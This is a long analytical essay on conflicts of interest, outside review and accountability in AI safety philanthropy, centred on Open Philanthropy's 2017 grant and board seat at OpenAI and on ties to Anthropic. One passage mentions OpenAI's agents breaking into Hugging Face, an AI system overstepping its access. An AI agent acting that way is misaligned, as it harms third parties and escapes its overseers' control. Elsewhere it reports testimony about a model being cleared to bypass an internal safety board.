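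On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down and stop racing. This doesn't fit the simplest accusation, that he uses grants to raise the value of his shares, because an investor trying to do that would be unlikely to call for a slowdown that day.

Karnofsky's position was more awkward. His wife is Daniela Amodei, whom Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names as president and co-founder. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025. He had been one of the most influential people at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, and for about his last three years there his wife was president of an AI company.

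Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion. A 1% rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each stake, more than the whole grant to Resolution. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each one's remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion.

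None of this shows that Karnofsky steered a grant to help Anthropic. He has had no formal say over the funder's grants since he left, well before it made the largest ones. But from 2021 a strict policy would have required him to recuse himself from any grant that could plausibly affect the company, and that category has no clear limit. Training programmes supply AI companies with staff, and policy groups influence the rules those companies must follow. Even research with no commercial aim can make a product safer and easier to sell. Karnofsky had so much influence over AI strategy that recusing himself from everything relevant might have meant giving up most of his job.

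Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. The public summary doesn't name the companies or explain what happens to shares staff already owned when they joined.

The listing also affects where future money for AI safety will come from. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the co-founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price. One percent of that would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. Many employees also have fortunes to give away, although they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

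Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood, which runs on money from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. If the next wave of funding comes from people who own AI shares, groups like Redwood will be investigating companies that made their donors rich.

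Donors can reduce this problem by selling their shares before they give, or by letting someone with no stake choose the grants. The funder could disclose which of its large donors hold shares in AI companies. Its conflict policy, as summarised, covers only investments by staff.

### Who works on the grants

Intellectual ties are harder to document, but one critic tried in 2025. Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund an advocacy group he had run in Washington, so he had his own reasons to be unhappy. He asked why funders paid for so much AI policy research and so little lobbying, and suspected that they favoured people like themselves.

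He read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff who appeared to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and four other funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview, and Macroscopic Ventures, which makes investments as well as grants. He counted people as experts in political advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading people to take a political position. He found one person who clearly qualified, five borderline cases, and ten people with minor experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, for a total of five.

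He counted 15 people whose background was mainly in "academic-style" research, then added fractions for some of the others to reach 19, or nearly four researchers for every advocate.

The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls, ranging from about two to one if all five count as advocates to nearly nine to one if all five count as researchers. He also counted recent graduates and people who had studied policy at Washington think tanks as researchers, though some of those from think tanks may know a good deal about how Congress works. A LinkedIn profile is a crude guide to what someone knows, and the census left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders.

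Researchers still outnumber advocates under any of these counts. That doesn't prove bias, because a funder with good reasons to back research would also hire researchers. The critic thought his earlier essays had ruled out such reasons, but a reader who disagrees with him about strategy has little reason to accept his explanation. He himself says that Open Philanthropy had begun to fill the gap when it hired a governance expert in April 2025.

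The funders consult outside political experts. He replied that many of these experts were junior people who had only recently moved to Washington, and that nobody had to record when or why they overruled such advice.

His second point, perhaps more damaging, was that almost nobody on the AI grant teams had worked in grantmaking outside effective altruism. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which independent judges scored applications against published criteria. A rehousing programme, for instance, could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. He wanted AI funders to write down similar criteria but still be able to overrule the score if they explained why.

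Written criteria are a better remedy for intellectual ties than recusal. They don't remove shared assumptions, but they let outsiders see and object to them. They also make favouritism harder, since an investigator who wants to help a friend has to give a score that others can check against the application.

A related complaint is that funders in effective altruism prefer "value-aligned" people, who share the movement's outlook, to established experts. One forum user with experience in airborne disease said that the lack of expertise in the movement's pandemic work was stunning, and that other specialists agreed. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund asked for examples of grants it had been wrong to make or to miss. The critic offered to talk privately but would not dispute particular grants in public. That is understandable in a field with few funders, but it leaves readers with only a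 general impression of pandemic work at a different fund, rather than evidence about Open Philanthropy's AI grants.

### Critics outside the movement

Journalists and politicians have also cited the same ties in criticising Open Philanthropy's wider influence on AI policy. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article pointed to the funder's links with OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics worried that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and rules that suited the leading companies.

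The payments were real, and a reader of a grants database could easily have missed their combined significance. But knowing who paid a fellow doesn't show what the fellow did or whether the funder gave instructions. The story is also about influence over government, which a funder could have too much of even if it chose its grantees fairly.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. He was criticising the company and its lobbying, so his accusation is weak evidence about how Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation, assessed its grants. He also had interests of his own, as a venture capitalist and an opponent of the state laws that Anthropic supported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has documented which AI safety groups share the same few funders. Her maps show how much the field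 depends on a handful of donors, but not whether a better applicant lost out, because lists of grants leave out rejected applications.

The funder, its grantees and Anthropic also look less like a single bloc than they once did. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, but that prominent people in that community broke with the company before the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

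### Whether outsiders could have judged the grants

The usual defence is that the field was so small that anyone able to judge a proposal probably knew the applicant. This is largely true. Even in March 2026, Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. There would have been far fewer in 2017.

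Close contact with a field also helps investigators hear about promising people before they have a track record. Hazell quotes Berger's account of MATS, which was a students' side project when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019. A panel of distinguished outsiders might well have turned it down. MATS had five fellows in its first group. It now trains about 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

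Outsiders have biases too. A professor of machine learning might undervalue work that doesn't lead to papers, and an engineer at an AI company might dislike a proposal to regulate the company. In 2016 many experts would have dismissed the subject as science fiction, and a panel of them could have prevented the programme from starting.

The funder can avoid that last problem by choosing the cause itself and asking outsiders narrower questions. Someone who thinks AI risk is overblown can still judge whether a laboratory's budget is reasonable or its research plan competent. The 2025 census similarly suggested hiring grantmakers from mainstream foundations to assess budgets, organisation and targets, while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge.

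Science funders already work this way. The US National Institutes of Health sends applications to panels of outside scientists. A panel member who works at the applicant's university or has recently collaborated with the applicant leaves the room while the others discuss the proposal. Many scientific specialities are small too, so panels often draw on neighbouring fields. Some universities have a standing committee that reviews the financial interests of researchers who receive federal money. At UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, faculty members judge whether such an interest is related to the proposed research and amounts to a conflict.

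The US National Science Foundation, which also relies on outside reviewers, has run a grant programme on AI safety with Open Philanthropy, whose staff took part in evaluating the projects. So outside review of this kind of work is possible, at least for academic research. It is slow, since scheduling a university panel may take as long as Coefficient Giving took to approve Resolution's whole grant, and it suits confidential policy work less well.

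Having two outside reviewers each spend ten hours on every one of the 226 public AI safety grants of 2025, at $200 an hour, would have cost about $900,000, or less than a quarter of 1% of the $400 million in grants. Finding the reviewers would have been harder than paying them, but the funder could have started with the largest grants and those where an investigator had declared a close tie to the grantee.

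Even a funder in a hurry can get outside review, by approving the first part of a grant itself and asking outsiders to look at the project before it pays the rest. Resolution's grant could work this way, since about a third of the money is conditional.

Recusal has also become more practical. When six people on the funder's side had ties to one small institute, hardly anyone was left to take over. Coefficient Giving now has about 70 people working on AI safety. Some of them may not be investigators, but for most grants it should be able to find a colleague without a close personal tie. The excuse that everyone knows everyone is therefore much weaker than it was in 2017.

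The funder could also publish how many AI grants each year involved a declared tie, how many of those went to an independent reviewer, and how many led to a recusal. It stopped publishing individual disclosures partly to protect people's privacy, and these totals wouldn't identify anyone.

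## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics are right that the funder relied on advisers who included two OpenAI employees, and it doesn't seem to have published any of the reviews it planned. It is much harder to judge whether the grant was a mistake, because that depends mostly on what Karnofsky achieved as a director, and neither he nor the funder has revealed much about that.

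### The terms and the case for them

OpenAI was then a non-profit less than two years old, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy would give it $10 million a year for three years as general support, to spend however it liked. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, study of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research.

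Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant in about 1,700 words. It had stopped explaining most grants in detail by then, but made an exception because this one was so large and unusual. It expected the main benefit to come from influencing how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It thought the money would probably do some good too, but didn't justify the grant on that basis.

Open Philanthropy's reasoning started from the few groups outside universities and government that were trying to build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. It expected these groups to affect how seriously the field took safety, and to help shape policy if transformative AI arrived soon. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit this description. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was the one where a donor could hope for a seat on the board.

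Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead. A close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many futures, whereas a particular line of safety research might help in only a few. The prediction about OpenAI's importance has turned out to be right.

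When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why its $30 million grant to OpenAI was so much bigger than its other AI grants. Seven months later, it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million, an eighth as much, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. It wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the OpenAI grant would be "prohibitively difficult" and offered a few notes instead. In them, it explained why it wanted to be close to OpenAI,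 but not why this should cost $30 million rather than $10 million.

Critics also object that Open Philanthropy gave no estimate of how much the partnership might reduce the risk from AI, how likely it was to fail, or what the same money could do elsewhere. One critic calculated in 2024 that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years at 2017 costs, or four years at 2020 costs.

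OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead. It then discussed the proposal with OpenAI's leaders, its own technical advisers and other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups. So some outsiders had a chance to comment, but the grant page doesn't include their names or views.

### Whether the money strengthened a dangerous company

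Within weeks of the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the research did lead there, he argued, a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind to hurry. Each laboratory would be tempted to skip safety checks for fear that the other would finish first, and OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help less careful groups catch up.

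Hoffman thought it more likely that the research didn't lead there. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on the long-run problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, and it would take up a fair amount of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

Commenters replied that there was no two-way race to start. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had probably alarmed governments in Asia more than anything OpenAI had done. This is a reasonable answer to Hoffman, but it is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which had justified the grant by arguing that OpenAI was one of only two groups that clearly mattered. OpenAI has since become a leading developer of the most capable AI, which supports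 Hoffman's worry about a race more than his worry about a distraction.

Objections to OpenAI count against the grant only if the grant changed something. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had plainly been involved put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the money at "effectively 0%". The forum now shows these comments without a name, but an archive of the site lists them under Dustin Moskovitz's account. The commenter also mentions having served on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and Good Ventures announced in 2012 that Moskovitz was joining that board. So the claim comes from the grantmaker's main funder, who knew a great deal about the decision and had an obvious interest in defending it.

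After rereading some messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Its other early donors might instead have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down, and he was sceptical that it had sped anything up.

Few critics claim that OpenAI would never have existed without the grant, however. One reply to Moskovitz was that they are imagining an OpenAI with less money, or one that had to accept worse terms from investors. So it matters how large $30 million was relative to the rest of OpenAI's funds. Hoffman put it at 3%, based on the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. But pledges are not the same as money received, and Elon Musk, one of the founders, contributed only about $38 million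 in OpenAI's non-profit years, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its running costs, which implies total running costs of roughly $32 million. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of that total. The whole grant was equal to about 11 months of spending at the 2017 rate, and less as the organisation grew.

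Another forum user argued that the grant's effect depended heavily on how much other money OpenAI had. Suppose research is like drawing balls from an urn, and each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, success would be almost certain and the extra money would make almost no difference. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy, saying that he had seen investors put more money into Vicarious because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress along the way.

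Both sides could be right about the 11 months. The grant may have paid for research that made AI more capable, and may also have delayed OpenAI's search for commercial money, which later came in far larger amounts. Outsiders can't tell which effect was bigger. Moskovitz now seems less settled about such grants. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he discussed his support for OpenAI and Anthropic, called the tension between building capabilities and creating dangers "super real" and said he didn't feel he had resolved it.

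Restricting the money to safety research, as OpenAI's original request would have allowed, might have answered part of the objection. Hoffman wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised if the grant had paid for a good safety programme that OpenAI's internal politics had made hard to fund. But a restriction does little if the organisation would have paid for the same research anyway and can now spend that money on something else.

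### What OpenAI gained besides money

In his second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that OpenAI wouldn't give up a board seat for a grant worth only 3% of its funds unless it was also getting something else. He thought this was the visible support of the main funder of AI safety. In a year's time, he expected, someone deciding where to work or give would see OpenAI on the funder's list of safety grants and take this as a recommendation. If the safety groups that depended on the same funder also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer would think everyone agreed.

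One commenter asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed such help, since it already had famous founders, plenty of money and all the researchers it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a seat for free, and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other people. Another commenter thought the grant might be a three-year trial, with more money to follow if it went well. Hoffman objected that most of the alternative explanations he had heard assumed someone was misleading the public about the deal.

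Moskovitz gave a simpler account, writing that young organisations commonly give board seats to major backers. He also wrote that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its chief executive, had asked whether Open Philanthropy would like to join in and wouldn't have minded a refusal. This fairly answers the suspicion that OpenAI was desperate for an endorsement. But if the seat was so easy to get, Open Philanthropy might have got it for much less than $30 million.

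Hoffman argued in the comments that if the grant substantially expanded OpenAI's work, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous, and that if it didn't, the endorsement was probably worth more to OpenAI than the cash. The estimate of 11 months' spending puts the grant between these two cases, so both objections partly apply.

Nobody has measured how many people joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy backed it. One defender of the grant, who thought it was probably Open Philanthropy's best ever, guessed that OpenAI employees with ties to effective altruism had sped up AI by six months to three years. He thought the effect of the money was tiny by comparison. He didn't hold the grant responsible for most of those employees being there, and he thought their presence had probably done more good than harm, because some worked on safety and they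 gained influence inside the company. But if his guess is even roughly right, a small effect of the grant on recruitment could outweigh the effect of the money.

The grant page lists greater legitimacy for safety research as a benefit of working closely with a respected laboratory. It doesn't discuss the possibility that the same association could make the laboratory look more responsible, whether or not it was.

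### The people behind the decision

Open Philanthropy disclosed its unusually close relationships with OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The shorter notice by Good Ventures gives the same terms and rationale but omits the relationships.

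When a forum user raised this as a conflict of interest, another, who mistakenly thought that all these people worked for Open Philanthropy, asked what the problem was. Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It consulted its technical advisers again while investigating the grant. The grant page doesn't state whether Amodei and Christiano took part in those discussions.

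The grant page doesn't name the investigator either, although the page for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's October grant does. The investigator must have been Karnofsky or someone who worked for him. The plan under assessment was for Karnofsky, the head of the organisation, to join the board of his future brother-in-law's employer.

The disclosures also don't mention that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had led a $15 million investment in Vicarious in 2012. Open Philanthropy thought that Vicarious might belong with OpenAI and DeepMind, but wrote that it didn't have enough information to be confident. Moskovitz may have had a duty to keep what he learned on Vicarious's board confidential, and it is unclear whether Good Ventures still held a stake by 2017. Even so, readers would have wanted to know about the investment.

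The advisers may still have been right about OpenAI's importance, and advisers with no ties would probably have named the same two laboratories. Friendship is more likely to have affected the more subjective judgements that OpenAI's leaders shared the funder's values and that a sympathetic director could influence them.

Later events have cast doubt on the first of these. In May 2026 OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting …*). But testimony about one incident is poor evidence of what a careful investigator could have found in 2017.

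### What came of the board seat

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces the grant and the board seat |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary |
| Early 2020 | The three-year term ends and the in-depth review falls due |
| 2021 | Karnofsky leaves the board, and Helen Toner joins it |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |

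Karnofsky defended the grant in Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a podcast interview from January 2023. He said much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, which had been important and had brought benefits. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. His overall verdict is unclear, because in the published transcript he looks back on the grant as neither "one of the better grants we've made" nor one of the worse.

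He gave no example of a decision that he had changed. Moskovitz was no more specific when a forum user asked how Open Philanthropy had used the seat. He wasn't sure what could legally be shared, and he pointed out that it is difficult to prove what any one director has achieved. He wrote that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered an Open Philanthropy employee mentioning positive changes that she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements, but this account is second-hand and outsiders can't check it.

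Some defenders have pointed to OpenAI's later conduct instead. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, one forum user thought the grant had already proved worthwhile. Someone replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, and that the power used to train AI systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. The announcement also came two years after Karnofsky left the board, so he may have had nothing to do with it.

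A little evidence suggests that Karnofsky's board seat gave him a limited view of OpenAI. When asked in 2022 about agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, he said he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. A critic argued in 2024 that a former director who had overseen governance could have asked his contacts.

The personal ties had their clearest effect in 2021, when Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence over OpenAI, and it lost its director there because of the family connection it had disclosed four years earlier.

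Open Philanthropy may have kept some influence over the board after Karnofsky left. Toner, who joined the board that year, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Some people speculate that Karnofsky recommended her. Forum users who have discussed the arrangement believe that Open Philanthropy had no legal right to name a successor, and that the seat had depended on the other directors' goodwill.

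In November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner and Tasha McCauley, both among the four, had links to effective altruism. Many of OpenAI's staff objected and Altman returned. Toner and McCauley then left, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts. Toner said the board had acted to protect its ability to supervise the company.

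Critics see this as proof that the influence was worthless, since it failed when somebody finally used it. One defender replied that Altman's return wasn't inevitable, citing prediction markets that had shown a real chance he would stay out. Another forum user thought the grant was still defensible and the real mistake was losing the seat without much of a fight. The credit or blame due to the 2017 grant depends on whether Toner would have joined the board without it. If she would have, the seat's direct effect probably ended in 2021.

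### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It intended to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks.

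Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the results of any of these reviews. The grant page still had no update in April 2024, seven years after the grant. Staff may have carried out the informal reviews in private. The conversation Moskovitz mentions shows that he and Karnofsky did revisit the decision at some point, but both of them had been responsible for it.

The three-year review would have been especially useful because it was due about a year after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Open Philanthropy had chosen to back a non-profit whose leaders seemed to share its values, and could have used the review to say whether the new structure had changed its mind.

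The confidentiality that Moskovitz mentions is a real obstacle. A director can't publish private arguments with colleagues, so Open Philanthropy had chosen a method whose results would always be hard to show. It could still have published a paragraph, without breaking any confidences, stating whether OpenAI had passed the funder's own test for renewal, which was whether it seemed "a significant positive force".

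By 2024 some critics wanted more than a review. One argued on a forum that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no stake in getting them right. He wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision that Karnofsky or Christiano had been involved in. He thought the grant was a bad one because it had achieved little for OpenAI's governance, made the company look safer than it was, drawn people to work there, and possibly sped up AI.

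Other users thought he was condemning the people before showing that the decision was bad. One compared the grant to an engineering failure, which a good company investigates without blaming anyone so that staff will admit what went wrong. Someone replied that such investigations work because the head of a company can order them and change things afterwards, and asked who Karnofsky was accountable to. I think both are right, because an inquiry would need help from the people who made the grant, and no outsider had the power to start one. Karnofsky went on running Open Philanthropy for years, and there is no public sign that anyone lost authority because of the grant. But that would be a failure of accountability only if the decision was bad given the evidence available in 2017.

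### Which safeguard might have changed the decision

Comparing the grant with malaria nets would almost certainly not have stopped it, because the grant had to reduce risk only slightly to match the nets, and anyone who believed the published case would have expected a far larger reduction. The separate budgets came after the grant, so they can't explain it.

The grant page covers only benefits, but an estimate of the harm would have been more useful than an estimate of lives saved. Suppose the seat had a 10% chance of leading to decisions that cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is then a reduction of one in 100,000. If the money and the endorsement raised the risk by one in 200,000, the grant still saves 40,000 lives in expectation, at $750 each. If they raised it by one in 50,000, the grant causes a net loss of 80,000 lives in expectation. These figures are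 invented, but they show that whether the grant was good or terrible depends on the size of the harm.

Writing that number down might not have changed the result, because staff who liked the grant would probably have chosen a low number. Karnofsky told Patel that for big decisions Open Philanthropy often tried very hard to understand the possible harm, so staff may have written a number down privately. But if Open Philanthropy had published it, Hoffman could have disputed it in April 2017, before OpenAI had received most of the money.

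Recusal seems unlikely to have led to a refusal. If Karnofsky had left the decision to a colleague, the colleague would still have been judging a plan made for the head of the organisation. A stricter form of recusal, in which someone without family ties took the board seat, might have made more difference. Open Philanthropy would have lost the benefit of Karnofsky's seniority and his good relations with OpenAI's staff, but the other director wouldn't have had to leave when Daniela Amodei helped to found a competitor.

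Outside reviewers with no connection to OpenAI would have had the best chance of changing the grant, though probably its terms rather than the decision to make it. Staff already knew the main objection, since the sources listed on the grant page include *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that Hoffman recommends for the case against OpenAI's early philosophy. Reviewers would have added little new information, but with them involved, somebody would have had to answer that objection. Hoffman wrote that many people in the AI risk community had tried to defend OpenAI as originally conceived, but that none would endorse the defence as their own opinion. His acquaintances may not have been typical, but a panel drawn from the same community would at least have included sceptics.

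Such a panel could have asked for a smaller grant, for the money to be restricted to safety research, or for a written right to choose Karnofsky's successor. It could also have made each year's $10 million depend on whether OpenAI kept its structure and its commitments. OpenAI might have refused some of these conditions, particularly if Moskovitz is right that it didn't much mind whether Open Philanthropy joined. Open Philanthropy would then have learned, before paying anything, how much influence it was likely to have.

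Follow-up might have affected the later payments, though not the original decision. If the agreement allowed the funder to stop paying, a serious review in early 2019 could have raised doubts about the last $10 million as OpenAI prepared to create its for-profit arm. Other donors would also have learned from a review published in 2020 whether buying a seat at an AI company was worth copying.

Later events don't show whether any of these changes would have made the world safer. OpenAI's success shows that Open Philanthropy was right to think OpenAI important, but OpenAI would be just as important if the grant had done harm. Altman's return in 2023 shows that the board was weak by then, but Karnofsky may still have been useful on it between 2017 and 2021. And one disappointing result wouldn't prove that a funder that takes long shots was wrong to make the grant.

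The 2024 critic went further and claimed that the grant was obviously bad from the start. One reply was that people would have said so at the time if it had been obvious. Hoffman did say so publicly within weeks, and thoughtful people disagreed with him in the comments. This suggests the danger was foreseeable in 2017 but its size was open to dispute. An account from the directors of those years of which decisions Karnofsky influenced would do more to resolve the question than anything that has happened to OpenAI since.

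## Checks after the grant, and to whom the funder answers

Outsiders can rarely find out what became of an Open Philanthropy AI grant. Open Philanthropy has checked hundreds of its staff's predictions and published an overall score, but that score combines all causes. Donors can respond to a bad grant by withdrawing their money, but almost everyone else can only complain. Some of this is also true of global health, where GiveWell has followed up on its recommendations less thoroughly than its reputation suggests.

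Accountability requires a report of results and people who can act on it, for instance by withholding money or replacing whoever is in charge.

### Hoffman's argument about borrowed trust

A few weeks after the OpenAI grant, Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* that Open Philanthropy was relying on trust that GiveWell had earned. Hoffman credited GiveWell with asking how much good a charity does per dollar. But GiveWell measured its own success by visits to its website and donations made on its advice, which showed only how much people trusted it. Open Philanthropy then used that trust to move into work that was harder to check, going from choosing among existing charities to helping design new programmes, and then to buying a say in OpenAI's decisions. Each move required more trust, and as far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had checked whether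 the earlier predictions had come true.

He compared this to a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart for earning stickers through good behaviour, and who proudly covered it with stickers herself. He argued that if forecasters never have to answer for their forecasts, there is no reason to believe they are accurate. He thought outsiders should wait for results before trusting Open Philanthropy with more.

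Hoffman also criticised GiveWell's follow-up. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, a charity that improved the supply of vaccines in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity more than $2 million. By that estimate, the money should have saved over 2,000 people. GiveWell later re-examined the evidence and came to doubt its conclusion, but it still counted the $2 million towards its own impact and never published a study of what the money had achieved. It told Hoffman that it hadn't made such a study a priority because it had already found problems with the programme's expansion and reasons to doubt the original pilot.

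GiveWell knew more about malaria nets. It had evidence that the nets arrived and that people used them, but it didn't check whether malaria then declined in those places. The Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies the nets, shared some figures on malaria cases in 2016 but thought them too unreliable to show a trend, and GiveWell decided not to keep tracking them. In 2013 GiveWell had also stopped commissioning outside reviews of its work, and it hadn't resumed by 2017.

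So the contrast between global health and AI is weaker than critics of AI grants usually suggest, but it is real. Trials have shown that bed nets save lives when people sleep under them. The remaining doubt is whether they work as well in a particular district years later. With an AI grant, nobody has tested most of the steps between the money and a lower risk of catastrophe.

One reader replied to Hoffman that public checks mattered little, because nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, which could question the staff directly. The reader expected most grants to show results within about two years, so Good Ventures could judge them before it had spent a tenth of what it planned to give. The reader added that people may first try a restaurant because of its reputation, but they go back because they liked the food. Hoffman answered that diners can taste their food,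 whereas donors who follow bad advice about charities may never find out that it was bad. Good Ventures has the same problem, since staff can explain to Tuna and Moskovitz why they made an AI grant but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

The reader's reply also doesn't cover donors outside Good Ventures. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, invited the public to give through four new funds, all managed by staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Those donors had to rely on reputation much more than Good Ventures did.

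### Scoring the staff's forecasts

Open Philanthropy did something close to what Hoffman wanted, at least for short-term predictions. When investigators recommend a grant, they can add forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 of these forecasts by March 2022, roughly one for every $1 million granted. Of those, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, many of them because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal.

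The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, which means that events that staff gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and so on. The main exception was forecasts with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. But there were only eight of those, so they don't prove much.

Prieto also reported a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff got 0.217, about the same as untrained volunteers in the first year of a well-known forecasting tournament, though the questions were different.

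A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. About half of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between grants. Staff scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on a measure of how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, and Prieto wasn't sure that more effort would be worthwhile.

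There are several reasons not to treat this as an independent audit. The person who made a forecast usually scored it as well, and Prieto acknowledged that this could bias the results. Some forecasts were about the funder's own opinion, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work very good. These are reasonable things to predict, but they can happen even if the grant achieves nothing. Only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and the benefits of many AI grants, if there are any, may take longer to appear.

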